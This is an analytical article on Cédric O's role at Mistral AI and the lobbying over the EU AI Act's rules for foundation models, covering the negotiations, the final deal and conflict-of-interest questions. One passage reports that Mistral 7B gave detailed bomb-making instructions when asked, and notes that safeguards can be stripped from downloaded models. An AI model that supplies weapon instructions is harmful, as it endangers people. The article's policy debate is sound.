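# Cédric O, Mistral AI and the lobbying over the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models

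## The minister, the company and the draft law up to the summer of 2023

Cédric O (the surname is the single letter) was France's digital minister until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder, shareholder and public affairs adviser of the AI company Mistral AI. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act with codes of conduct, a position Mistral had argued for. Critics accuse O of using contacts he made in office to benefit a company he partly owned. He answers that his views on regulation never changed.

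### The AI Act and the gap ChatGPT exposed

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, with rules that depended on the risk of each use. The proposal would ban a few uses. It classed uses with serious consequences for people, in fields such as hiring, education or law enforcement, as "high-risk" and would require testing, documentation and oversight for them. Most other uses would face few or no rules. The same image-recognition software could therefore be heavily regulated when used at a border post and almost unregulated when used to sort personal photos.

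This works when the seller knows what the product is for, but the seller of a foundation model often doesn't. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term for models trained on broad data that "can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks". OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, popularised the idea that one model could draft a poem, rank job applicants or summarise a medical file. Under the 2021 proposal, the developer of such a model could escape the high-risk duties, while a company that turned it into a hiring tool would bear them, even though that company had not chosen the training data and could not easily inspect the model. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes the proposal as "a poor fit for foundation models".

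Changing the Commission's proposal required the agreement of the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament. Each body first settles its own amendments. Their negotiators then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in sessions known as trilogues, to work towards a single text that both bodies must approve. The secrecy favours companies with good contacts. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, gives the example of a Microsoft position paper dated 13 October 2023, which responded to a change in the negotiations four days before the public heard of it.

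### What the Council and the Parliament wanted

The Council had taken up general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. France held its rotating presidency in the first half of 2022 and on 13 May, in O's last month as minister, circulated the compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The text replaced a clause under which selling a general-purpose system did not, by itself, bring that system under the Act. Any general-purpose system that someone might use in a high-risk setting, or build into a high-risk product, would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. The definition of a general-purpose system included open-source systems and pre-trained models.

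A provider could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith, and small and medium-sized companies were exempt altogether. A firm of Mistral's size in 2023 would very probably have qualified for that exemption. The document names no minister, and a presidency text is a bid for compromise among governments, so it is weak evidence of what O himself thought. But it does show that a French draft proposed binding duties on general-purpose AI while he was in charge of digital policy.

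The Council's final position was looser. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains that "certain requirements" for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose ones only through a later implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation that would follow a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. Member states would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. Their ambassadors approved this wording unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it unchanged on 6 December. ChatGPT, which would dominate the debate, was released less than two weeks after the ambassadors' vote.

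The Parliament was still drafting its position when ChatGPT was released. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that "are not risky at all". Heavy lobbying followed. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 declared meetings on AI between members and outside groups that month, the most in any month it examined. The Parliament then dropped the high-risk label and wrote separate duties for a new category, foundation models. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

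The duties stood in a new Article 28b. Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, the provider of a foundation model had to do the following before releasing it:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets that it had checked for suitability and bias;
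- test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, among other properties, with independent experts involved in evaluating it;
- limit energy use, once standards existed, and make consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let companies building on the model meet their own obligations;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

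Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

For a company like Mistral, the Parliament's version was very different from the Council's. It put the duties in the law itself, so governments would have no later chance to soften them. Article 28b applied whatever the model was for, had no exemption for small firms, and expressly covered models released under free and open-source licences, the kind of model that became Mistral's main attraction. Rights advocates thought the article did too little. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, complained that it covered foundation models only "to a limited extent" and was much narrower than the earlier plans for general-purpose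 systems.

It is hard to judge how difficult compliance would have been. A Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that providers at the time largely fell short of the draft requirements, above all on copyrighted data and energy use. This could mean that the requirements were onerous, or equally that companies had not been disclosing things they knew.

### From minister to co-founder

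According to his biography at the Prairie Institute, a French AI research institute, O advised the finance minister Pierre Moscovici from 2012 to 2014 and then worked for the aerospace group Safran. He was a founding member of En Marche, Emmanuel Macron's political movement, and treasurer of Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. From May 2017 he advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy. In March 2019 he joined the government as secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior ministerial post he held until May 2022.

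The job gave him a working knowledge of how the EU makes law. During the French presidency, O negotiated the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms over illegal and harmful content, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms' market power. He told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that he had personally closed both negotiations and still considered both laws "excellent", according to the hearing record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

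On AI, too, the minister sounded favourable to regulation. At a technology conference in New York in 2022 he said "we need more regulation", even if that meant Europe having a different framework from the American one. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) presents this as the opposite of what he argued a year later. The contrast is real, but he was speaking generally and before Article 28b was written, so the remark is weak evidence of what he would have thought of that article.

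Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google's DeepMind, founded Mistral with two researchers from Meta, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, and became its chief executive. Most accounts date the company to April 2023, and some to May. It raised €105 million about four weeks after its founding, when it had a staff of around twenty.

O was one of several advisers to the three founders. The fullest account of how the company came together is a Bloomberg profile of Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, head of the health insurer Alan, which Fortune carried in January 2025. In the summer of 2022 Samuelian-Werve, worried that Europe would miss out on AI, took the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page plan for a non-profit with state backing. He later joined forces with Mensch's group, which dropped the non-profit idea. Samuelian-Werve takes credit for bringing in a large majority of Mistral's investors,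 and he helped win its early customers. O appears in the profile once, as an adviser and major shareholder alongside Samuelian-Werve and Charles Gorintin, Alan's other founder.

That silence suggests that O's contribution lay outside the commercial side. His Prairie Institute biography describes him as a "non-executive co-founder", meaning he had no management post. At the 2026 hearing, the committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, said that O held his shares through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. O then took the oath and did not dispute this. Corporate Europe Observatory calls him the company's "main lobbyist", and its researcher Bram Vranken wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office over the summer of 2023 with O in charge of EU relations. These descriptions are compatible,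 since an adviser without an executive title can still be the person who deals with governments. O did this work under conditions that the HATVP, the French authority that reviews former ministers' private jobs, had attached to his move.

### Early access to officials

Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, including the AI Act, to discuss generative AI just over two months after the company was founded. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

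Both episodes come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. A meeting with Viola was unusual for a company of about twenty people, but not for the industry. By the group's count, 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. Polu's remark is stronger evidence because he was a beneficiary and had no reason to embarrass the president. But he spoke for Dust and did not say which announcement he meant, so his remark does not prove that Mistral changed French policy on the AI Act.

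Mistral's link with the French government became formal in September 2023, when the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up an advisory committee on generative AI. Its members included O and Mensch, along with people from Google, Meta and the French groups Renault and Dassault Systèmes. O and Mensch were therefore advising the government on AI while it was deciding its position for the trilogues, and their company had a direct stake in the result.

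### The open letter of June 2023

O first publicly opposed the Parliament's text two weeks after the vote. On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives published an open letter to the EU institutions, which O had organised with René Obermann, chairman of the aircraft maker Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founding partner of the venture capital firm La Famiglia.

The signatories included the chief executives of Renault and Siemens, according to Fortune (2023), and those of the telecoms companies Orange and Deutsche Telekom, according to Silicon Republic. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the American company Meta, also signed.

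The signatories argued that the draft would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty" without dealing with the real challenges. They wrote that companies developing foundation models would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and that innovative firms and investors would leave. According to The Decoder's *European companies say EU AI Act is a bad idea* (2023), they wanted a regulatory body of industry experts to monitor how the law was applied, in place of rigid compliance rules. That would have given the companies under supervision a good deal of influence.

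O told Reuters that the letter was directed mainly at the Parliament because it had decided "to move from a risk-based approach to a technology-based approach", which the original proposal had not done. Elsewhere he wrote that the foundation-model provisions would be "counterproductive" and would in practice prohibit European large language models from emerging.

The central question in the dispute was whether the law should regulate AI models themselves or only their uses, and O was still arguing for regulating only uses in 2026. He told the parliamentary inquiry that no law regulates hammers, although the law forbids hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where it will strike. A more practical objection is that some faults, such as biased training data, enter a model before any customer uses it, and only the developer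 is well placed to find them. A rule that covers only uses leaves those faults with companies that may be unable to fix them. O's argument is strongest on cost, because Article 28b would have imposed the same duties on a start-up as on Google, even if the start-up's model was never put to a sensitive use.

The letter also casts doubt on a date O gave at that hearing. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he said the rules he objects to appeared in September 2023, long after he had left office. But Article 28b dates from June, and he was campaigning against it before the end of that month. He may have meant the extra tier of duties for the most powerful models, which negotiators took up that autumn and which he criticised at length in the same testimony. He was already at Mistral in both June and September.

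## The push against binding rules for foundation models, October to December 2023

In the autumn of 2023 negotiators looked for a compromise between the Council, which wanted to leave duties for foundation models to later legislation, and the Parliament, whose Article 28b put the same duties on every model. They took up a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The Brussels news site Euractiv reported that Spain, which then held the Council presidency, set out possible compromises for the other governments on 17 October. A Parliament official told TIME that the two-tier idea had come from the Commission.

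The top tier was meant for models with capabilities beyond the state of the art, which "may not yet be fully understood". Corporate Europe Observatory reports that negotiators considered having independent auditors check these models regularly. The Future Society, a think tank, counted about ten providers that would fall into the tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. In theory, this suited a small European company much better than Article 28b did, since the heaviest duties would fall on its American competitors.

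### From near-agreement to deadlock

According to a chronology by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), a deal on these lines seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October, and the Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules. On 30 October the economy ministers of Italy, Germany and France (Adolfo Urso, Robert Habeck and Bruno Le Maire) met industry representatives in Rome. Their joint statement, which the Italian Embassy in Paris published in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, is mostly about industrial policy. The ministers wanted more venture capital, faster approval of joint projects and a European consortium to develop foundation models. On the AI Act they asked for "innovation-friendly" regulation, and Habeck added that rules should apply "where specific risks arise in application".

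Spain kept the tiers in its draft of 5 November, which required every provider to document its model's performance and limits and to prove that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a companion proposal that gave the Commission sole power to investigate compliance with some of these duties and to demand access to a model. Spain also proposed to abolish exemptions for open-source models, according to Mangin's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. This directly threatened Mistral, which had just released its first model for free.

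The talks broke down at a technical meeting on 10 November (Taylor Wessing dates it to the 9th). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that France and Germany led the resistance and argued that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer. The Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, said afterwards that when he left the room he would have given the plan a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%".

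### The non-paper

On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal position document, and the press had it within a day. In Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they start from the principle that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They proposed the following:

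- Developers of foundation models would be under "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in place of what the governments called "un-tested norms". The codes could draw on principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process.
- Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document explaining how a model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. It might give the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests.
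- A European AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should publish suspected violations.
- There would be no sanctions at first. Governments could add them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the problem, and then only after an impact assessment.
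- There would be no tiers, so a model from OpenAI would face the same regime as one from Mistral.
- Binding rules would apply to general-purpose AI systems, meaning products that companies build on a model. ChatGPT would be covered and GPT-4, the model underneath it, would not.

France, Germany and Italy rejected tiered rules even though tiers would have spared European start-ups. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, their reason was that if the rules bound only the large providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less and take their business elsewhere. Mistral also hoped to build models as powerful as its rivals', which would have put it in the top tier.

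Calling this scheme "mandatory" is generous. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. He also wrote that there would be no external check. That is an overstatement, because the governance body could have checked the model cards, and publicity is a kind of penalty. But the governments wrote only that the body "could" check the cards, and did not require it to.

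A Parliament official called the document "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Voss, who had thought the Parliament's early plans too broad, also rejected it. He wrote in a post that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act" (quoted in Meyer, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, 2023).

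### Mensch's argument for regulating uses

Mensch put Mistral's case that November in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. A foundation model, he wrote, is the engine behind an application, and "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He compared it to the programming language C, which criminals can use to write malware. The law bans the malware rather than the language, and engineers make networks more secure. In his view, foundation models work at a higher level of abstraction than C, but nothing in their behaviour justifies treating them differently. On this argument, the law should regulate how models are used, not the models themselves.

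Much of this is easy to accept. A model sitting on a server harms no user, and the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The argument depends on the claim that models are like C in the respects that matter, and here it is open to attack. (The engine is an awkward comparison in any case, as EU law limits the emissions of some engines before anyone builds them into a machine.)

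Unlike a C compiler, a foundation model can give a would-be criminal expertise. Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, gave detailed bomb-making instructions when asked, while its main competitors refused, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues more generally that few other products can give people instructions for malware or weapons. It adds that companies such as OpenAI already treat their models as products, because they charge for access to them.

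Mensch told Sifted's conference that the missing safeguards were "not a mistake". He thought the safest method was to build a model that answers everything and then instruct it on what it may answer. He said the application maker was responsible for those instructions, although companies like Mistral should supply the tools. This division of labour makes sense when there is an application maker, but anyone can download an open model and question it directly, in which case nobody has taken responsibility for limiting its answers.

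Another familiar objection was that firms building on a model may be unable to inspect or repair it. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, argued that correcting an error a thousand times in deployment costs more than correcting it once at the source, so the law should put the duty on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* likewise calls for due diligence along the whole value chain, "starting at the top", and warns against letting developers escape it through a boilerplate disclaimer.

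Mistral had a better reply to this objection than its American rivals, because its customers could download and modify the model, which GPT-4's users could not. That helps customers fix a model but helps them much less in inspecting it, because they can't tell from its parameters what data it was trained on. The three governments accepted part of the objection when they made model cards compulsory, since a card passes information about the model to downstream customers.

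Bareis wrote that the non-paper would move "all compliance and liability costs" from the biggest AI companies to thousands of small firms, public agencies and other users. "All" is too strong given the model cards, and most of these users would have had little to comply with because the heavy duties applied only to high-risk uses. But the complaint is fair for a small company selling a high-risk product such as hiring software.

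The start-ups replied that new entrants are small companies too. Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society that compliance would cost roughly 1% of total development costs for models trained with about 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training), and concluded that Mistral could and should pay it. But those models were expensive, and documentation and legal advice cost much the same whatever the size of the model, so they would take a larger share of the budget for a cheaper model like Mistral 7B. Estimates of compliance costs also leave out delay and the fear of liability, which matter more to a company without a large legal department.

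Finally, some risks exist before any customer has chosen a use. A developer copies protected works during training. A thief can steal a poorly guarded model, and Hacker warned that weak security in a model can open back doors in every product built on it. Supporters of regulating uses can answer that other laws cover some of these risks. Meta told governments that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". That is reasonable for copyright, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Mensch's principle handles that risk badly, though it works well for ordinary software risks.

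### The December deal

The Commission circulated a compromise text on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. It kept the tiers, which the governments had rejected, but replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model. Every provider would produce a model card, and models with systemic risk would come under additional monitoring. The Commission wanted to identify these models at first by their training compute. The text also adopted the governments' idea of codes of practice, which would be non-binding, and did not mention sanctions.

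Talks on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day Spain sent the governments a fuller draft, which the Council of the EU published. It required every provider to evaluate its model, document it, inform the companies building on it, respect copyright and summarise its training data. A footnote contained a request to mention model cards. The draft set the compute threshold for systemic risk at 10^26 FLOP and added a second trigger, 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Spain also asked the governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach when the member states' ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December.

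The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours, as Agence Europe reported, and spent much of the remaining time on law enforcement. They announced a political agreement on 8 December. This is how the result compares with what the two sides had wanted:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
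| All models | Risk reduction, data checks, independent evaluation, documentation, registration | Model cards | Technical documentation, information for firms building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| Most powerful models | The same duties | The same model cards | In addition: evaluation, adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
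| Open-source models | The same duties | The same model cards | Exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary; no exemption for models with systemic risk |
| Enforcement | Binding law, with fines | No sanctions at first | Binding law, with fines |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must release the model under a free licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The wording comes from a draft of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). A company that sells access to a model but does not publish its parameters gets no exemption for that model, even if it has released earlier models openly.

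Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the three governments. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the governments' joint opposition "largely successful", because negotiators had deleted most of the obligations the Parliament wanted. Both were partly right. The governments failed to prevent binding duties and a two-tier system, but they got much of what they wanted in the rules for ordinary models. Hacker called the minimum standards "extremely toothless", and they do resemble a compulsory model card with copyright rules added. Spain's draft a week earlier had still required every model to be evaluated, but the deal kept that requirement only for the top tier.

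The final Act kept the codes of conduct in another form. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by using a Code of Practice, which industry, scientists and civil society help to write. Unlike under the non-paper's proposal, a company that declines to sign still has the legal duties, which have applied since August 2025.

### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. A common estimate of training compute is

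6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or piece of a word. The factor of 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations as the training software works out how to correct it.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 123 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above it. The token count is illustrative, but it matters as much as the parameter count. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. Even with 15 trillion tokens, Mistral 7B would have needed only about a sixteenth of the threshold.

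In December 2023 Hacker knew of only one model that certainly exceeded the threshold, GPT-4, with Google's Gemini a possible second. He wanted the threshold set at 10^24 FLOP, which would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He would even have banned the open release of models around 10^23 FLOP, arguing that users can easily remove the safeguards from downloaded models. Such a ban would have been far worse for Mistral than anything in Article 28b.

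Compute is a crude measure of danger. During the trilogues, the research group Riesgos Catastróficos Globales pointed out that compute keeps getting cheaper, and that some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, carry significant risks with much less of it. The threshold is therefore only a presumption. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and may reassess a designation if the provider asks.

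### How far Mistral caused the shift

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that lobbying by Mistral and by Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that also developed foundation models, "tipped the scales". Part of the case rests on Mistral's access to Macron and the Commission, but the part about Aleph Alpha is better documented. Between June and November 2023 Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and Habeck, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at its August retreat. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, obtained papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications rather than models. The German government then took that position.

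During the negotiations, France and Germany named companies like Mistral as their reason for objecting. This is the most telling evidence, and it makes it hard to believe that the start-ups were irrelevant. But it doesn't establish who persuaded whom, because a government that already wanted a national champion would have cited Mistral even if no one from the company had contacted it.

The governments did want a competitive AI industry. An internal memo of April 2023, the month Mistral was founded, advised the German economy ministry to make itself "visible" in AI. The Rome statement treats AI throughout as a matter of competitiveness. Italy also signed the non-paper, though Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian company with a role like Mistral's. But France had proposed duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022 and later changed its position. The most obvious explanation is the arrival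 of a promising French developer, and O, who knew both the president and the legislation, was well placed to argue its case.

Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same argument before Mistral existed. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had made that case before it released ChatGPT. American companies also had far more resources than Mistral. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. By October, the American companies no longer agreed with one another. Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, while Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) opposed the new tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". The three governments rejected tiers altogether, which put them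 closer to Google than to Microsoft.

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that, according to many people involved, American lobbying declined towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work". If so, Mistral, as a European start-up, let ministers present lighter rules as a defence of Europe, which the Americans could not do. Mistral probably had influence because this gave France a reason to fight for an argument others were already making, and the fight nearly brought down the Act.

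The push's effect on the final text is less certain. The Parliament had given up uniform rules in October, before the breakdown and the non-paper, so neither can explain that concession, although earlier lobbying might. Pressure from the three governments is a more plausible explanation for the later retreat on duties for ordinary models. Aleph Alpha soon had little use for the concessions it had won. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July 2025 the company had turned from frontier models to services for businesses, including adapting other companies' models.

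## The conflict-of-interest criticism and the replies

For three years after leaving office, former French ministers must ask the HATVP, before taking a paid job, whether it is compatible with the post they held. O asked in May 2022, as he was leaving the government, about setting up a consultancy. The HATVP approved the plan on 14 June, subject to reservations. Much of the argument about his work for Mistral concerns what those reservations prohibited, which critics have sometimes overstated.

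### The reservations of June 2022

In the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), the authority looked first at the risk that O would commit a crime. Article 432-13 of the penal code punishes ministers who join companies they dealt with in office, with three years in prison and a fine of €200,000. A former minister commits the offence by working for, advising or investing in a private company if, in the previous three years, he had

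- supervised or controlled the company;
- signed a contract with it, or given an opinion on one; or
- proposed official decisions about its operations, or given an opinion on them.

The offence also covers firms that share at least 30% of their capital with such a company or have an exclusive contract with it. A minister can commit the offence without having done the company a favour.

The HATVP's other concern was that O might approach officials he had worked with, for himself or for a client, and so compromise the neutrality of the administration. It imposed four reservations:

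- **Companies he had dealt with.** O could not work for, advise or invest in any company that article 432-13 put off limits.
- **Contracts with ministries.** He could not provide services to the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until 20 May 2025. For the public accounts ministry, which he had left earlier, the ban ended on 6 July 2023.
- **Lobbying ministries.** He could not approach the same ministries, for lobbying or anything else, until the same dates.
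- **Lobbying former colleagues.** He could not approach ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office. The same went for his own former staff, and the staff of the ministers he had worked with, if they still held public posts. This ban ran for three years from the end of his working relationship with each person.

The HATVP also "suggests" that O consult it before taking on a client or buying a stake in the digital sector during those three years. He was not legally required to follow this advice.

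Corporate Europe Observatory correctly wrote that the HATVP had forbidden O to lobby his former colleagues in government, but it was wrong to add that he could not "own shares in tech companies". He could own shares in any technology company he had not dealt with as minister, though for a digital minister this still ruled out many firms. The HATVP refused to let him join the IT group Atos because administrations under his authority had supported it, according to *Portes tournantes*, a report by Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that monitors large companies.

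### What they meant for Mistral

Mistral was founded eleven months after O left office, so as minister he could not have supervised it, signed a contract with it or advised on its affairs. Article 432-13 could apply to his stake only if Mistral had ties to a company he had dealt with as minister.

The bans on lobbying are more relevant, but they had large gaps. The HATVP named neither the President of the Republic, who is not a member of the government under French law, nor any EU institution. O was therefore free to organise an open letter to Brussels, meet Commission officials and talk to Macron. He could not contact any former staff of his who had moved to the Élysée, because that ban applied wherever they held public office.

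The reservations did cover the ministers most directly concerned with France's position on the AI Act. Bruno Le Maire was economy minister both while O was in office and when the three governments met in Rome. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister in 2023, took office after O left, but the ban on approaching the digital ministry covered him too. If O had lobbied either of them for Mistral that autumn, he would have broken the terms of his approval.

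Corporate Europe Observatory argues that O played "an outsized role" in shaping the French position, but it doesn't identify any meeting or message in which he approached Le Maire, Barrot or their staff. The case for a breach is therefore inferred from the outcome, which could also have an innocent explanation. The reservations bound O but not his colleagues, so Mensch could visit the ministry himself and use whatever O had taught him about how it worked. This would have been legal, and it suggests that the rules do little to stop a company from benefiting from a former minister's knowledge.

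It is less clear whether O had to ask the HATVP about Mistral. Its June 2022 approval covered only the activity he had described, and he had to make a new request for any "new professional activity" within three years. O held his Mistral shares through Nopeunteo, the consultancy he founded in July 2022. If Mistral was simply a client in which the consultancy also invested, the HATVP had foreseen this and had only suggested that he consult it. But co-founding a company is more than taking on a client, and could well count as a new activity.

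O knew the procedure. On 10 October 2023 he asked about joining the board of Artefact, a consulting firm specialising in data and AI. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023), issued eleven days before the non-paper, approved the move and again barred him from lobbying his former services and colleagues. He made two more requests in 2024. The HATVP published four opinions on these projects and the original consultancy, none of which concerns Mistral, and no opinion on the company is publicly known.

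### The exchange in the Senate

Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, raised the case during questions to the government on 20 December 2023, twelve days after the political agreement on the AI Act. According to the Sénat's official summary (2023), she said O had influenced France's position and tried to weaken the regulation, acting as "the best advocate of the American giants". She asked how a former minister working for a company with its own interests could sit on the committee advising the government on AI.

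Barrot replied that preventing conflicts of interest among former ministers was the HATVP's job, and praised its rigour. He rejected the idea that private interests had dictated the French position. He said the government had listened to all sides and had been guided only by the general interest, and that France wanted European AI to escape the dominance of the American technology companies.

Morin-Desailly answered that Barrot was "defending the indefensible". She said that O had not declared Mistral to the HATVP, and that the affair had troubled Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act. She also recalled that O, as minister, had defended the choice of Microsoft to host France's health data platform. Every group applauded except the one supporting Macron. The chamber moved to the next question, so Barrot did not respond to the claim about the HATVP.

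That claim was the most damaging, because Barrot's defence depended on the HATVP having checked. If O never submitted Mistral to it, the authority's rigour was irrelevant to this case. No HATVP opinion on Mistral is known, which fits her claim but doesn't show that O broke a rule, since he may have been entitled to rely on the 2022 approval.

Barrot also left her question about the committee unanswered. French law defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which another interest could influence, "or appear to influence", the impartial exercise of a public function. A shareholder in an AI company who advises the state on AI policy comes close to that description, whatever his motives. The reservations did not settle the matter, because they restricted O's private activity, whereas he joined the committee at the government's invitation. Borne, who set up the committee, had been a minister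 alongside him, and although he could not lobby her for Mistral, he could advise her government on AI.

The best defence of O's appointment is that the committee also included people from Google and Meta, so it was clearly not a neutral body. That makes his presence less unusual, but it is a weak argument for relying on the committee's advice about regulation.

### The value of the shares

Morin-Desailly referred to press reports of O's "spectacular enrichment". Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in 2024 that his Mistral shares had "reportedly earned him 23 million euros". It did not say what he paid for them, so his profit cannot be calculated from its account. "Earned" is also misleading if he had not sold the shares, because a private company's shares are valued on paper, based on what the latest investors paid, and their owner may be unable to sell them for years.

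The €23 million figure is also old. Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* reports that the company was later valued at $24 billion. If O kept his shares, they are probably worth far more than €23 million, although each funding round reduces the percentage that earlier shareholders own. The exact amount matters little to the question of conflict, because O stood to gain a great deal if Mistral succeeded and he believed that the Parliament's rules threatened companies like it.

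The state investment bank Bpifrance also put public money into Mistral's first two funding rounds but would not disclose how much, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*. The French news site found the secrecy more worrying because O was a shareholder. The HATVP had not named Bpifrance in its reservations. Bpifrance also had ordinary reasons to invest, since its mandate is to finance French companies and private investors were eager to fund Mistral. Still, the bank could have eased some of the suspicion by publishing the amounts.

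### The HATVP's file

The HATVP has confirmed that it opened a file on O, as Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* reported. No outcome is publicly known, so the file neither establishes wrongdoing nor clears him.

O submitted two other jobs to the authority for review in 2024. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) allowed him to join the board of Solocal, a digital services company. Its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) allowed him to become chief executive of a new education company, of which he would own 49.5%. Both decisions came with reservations.

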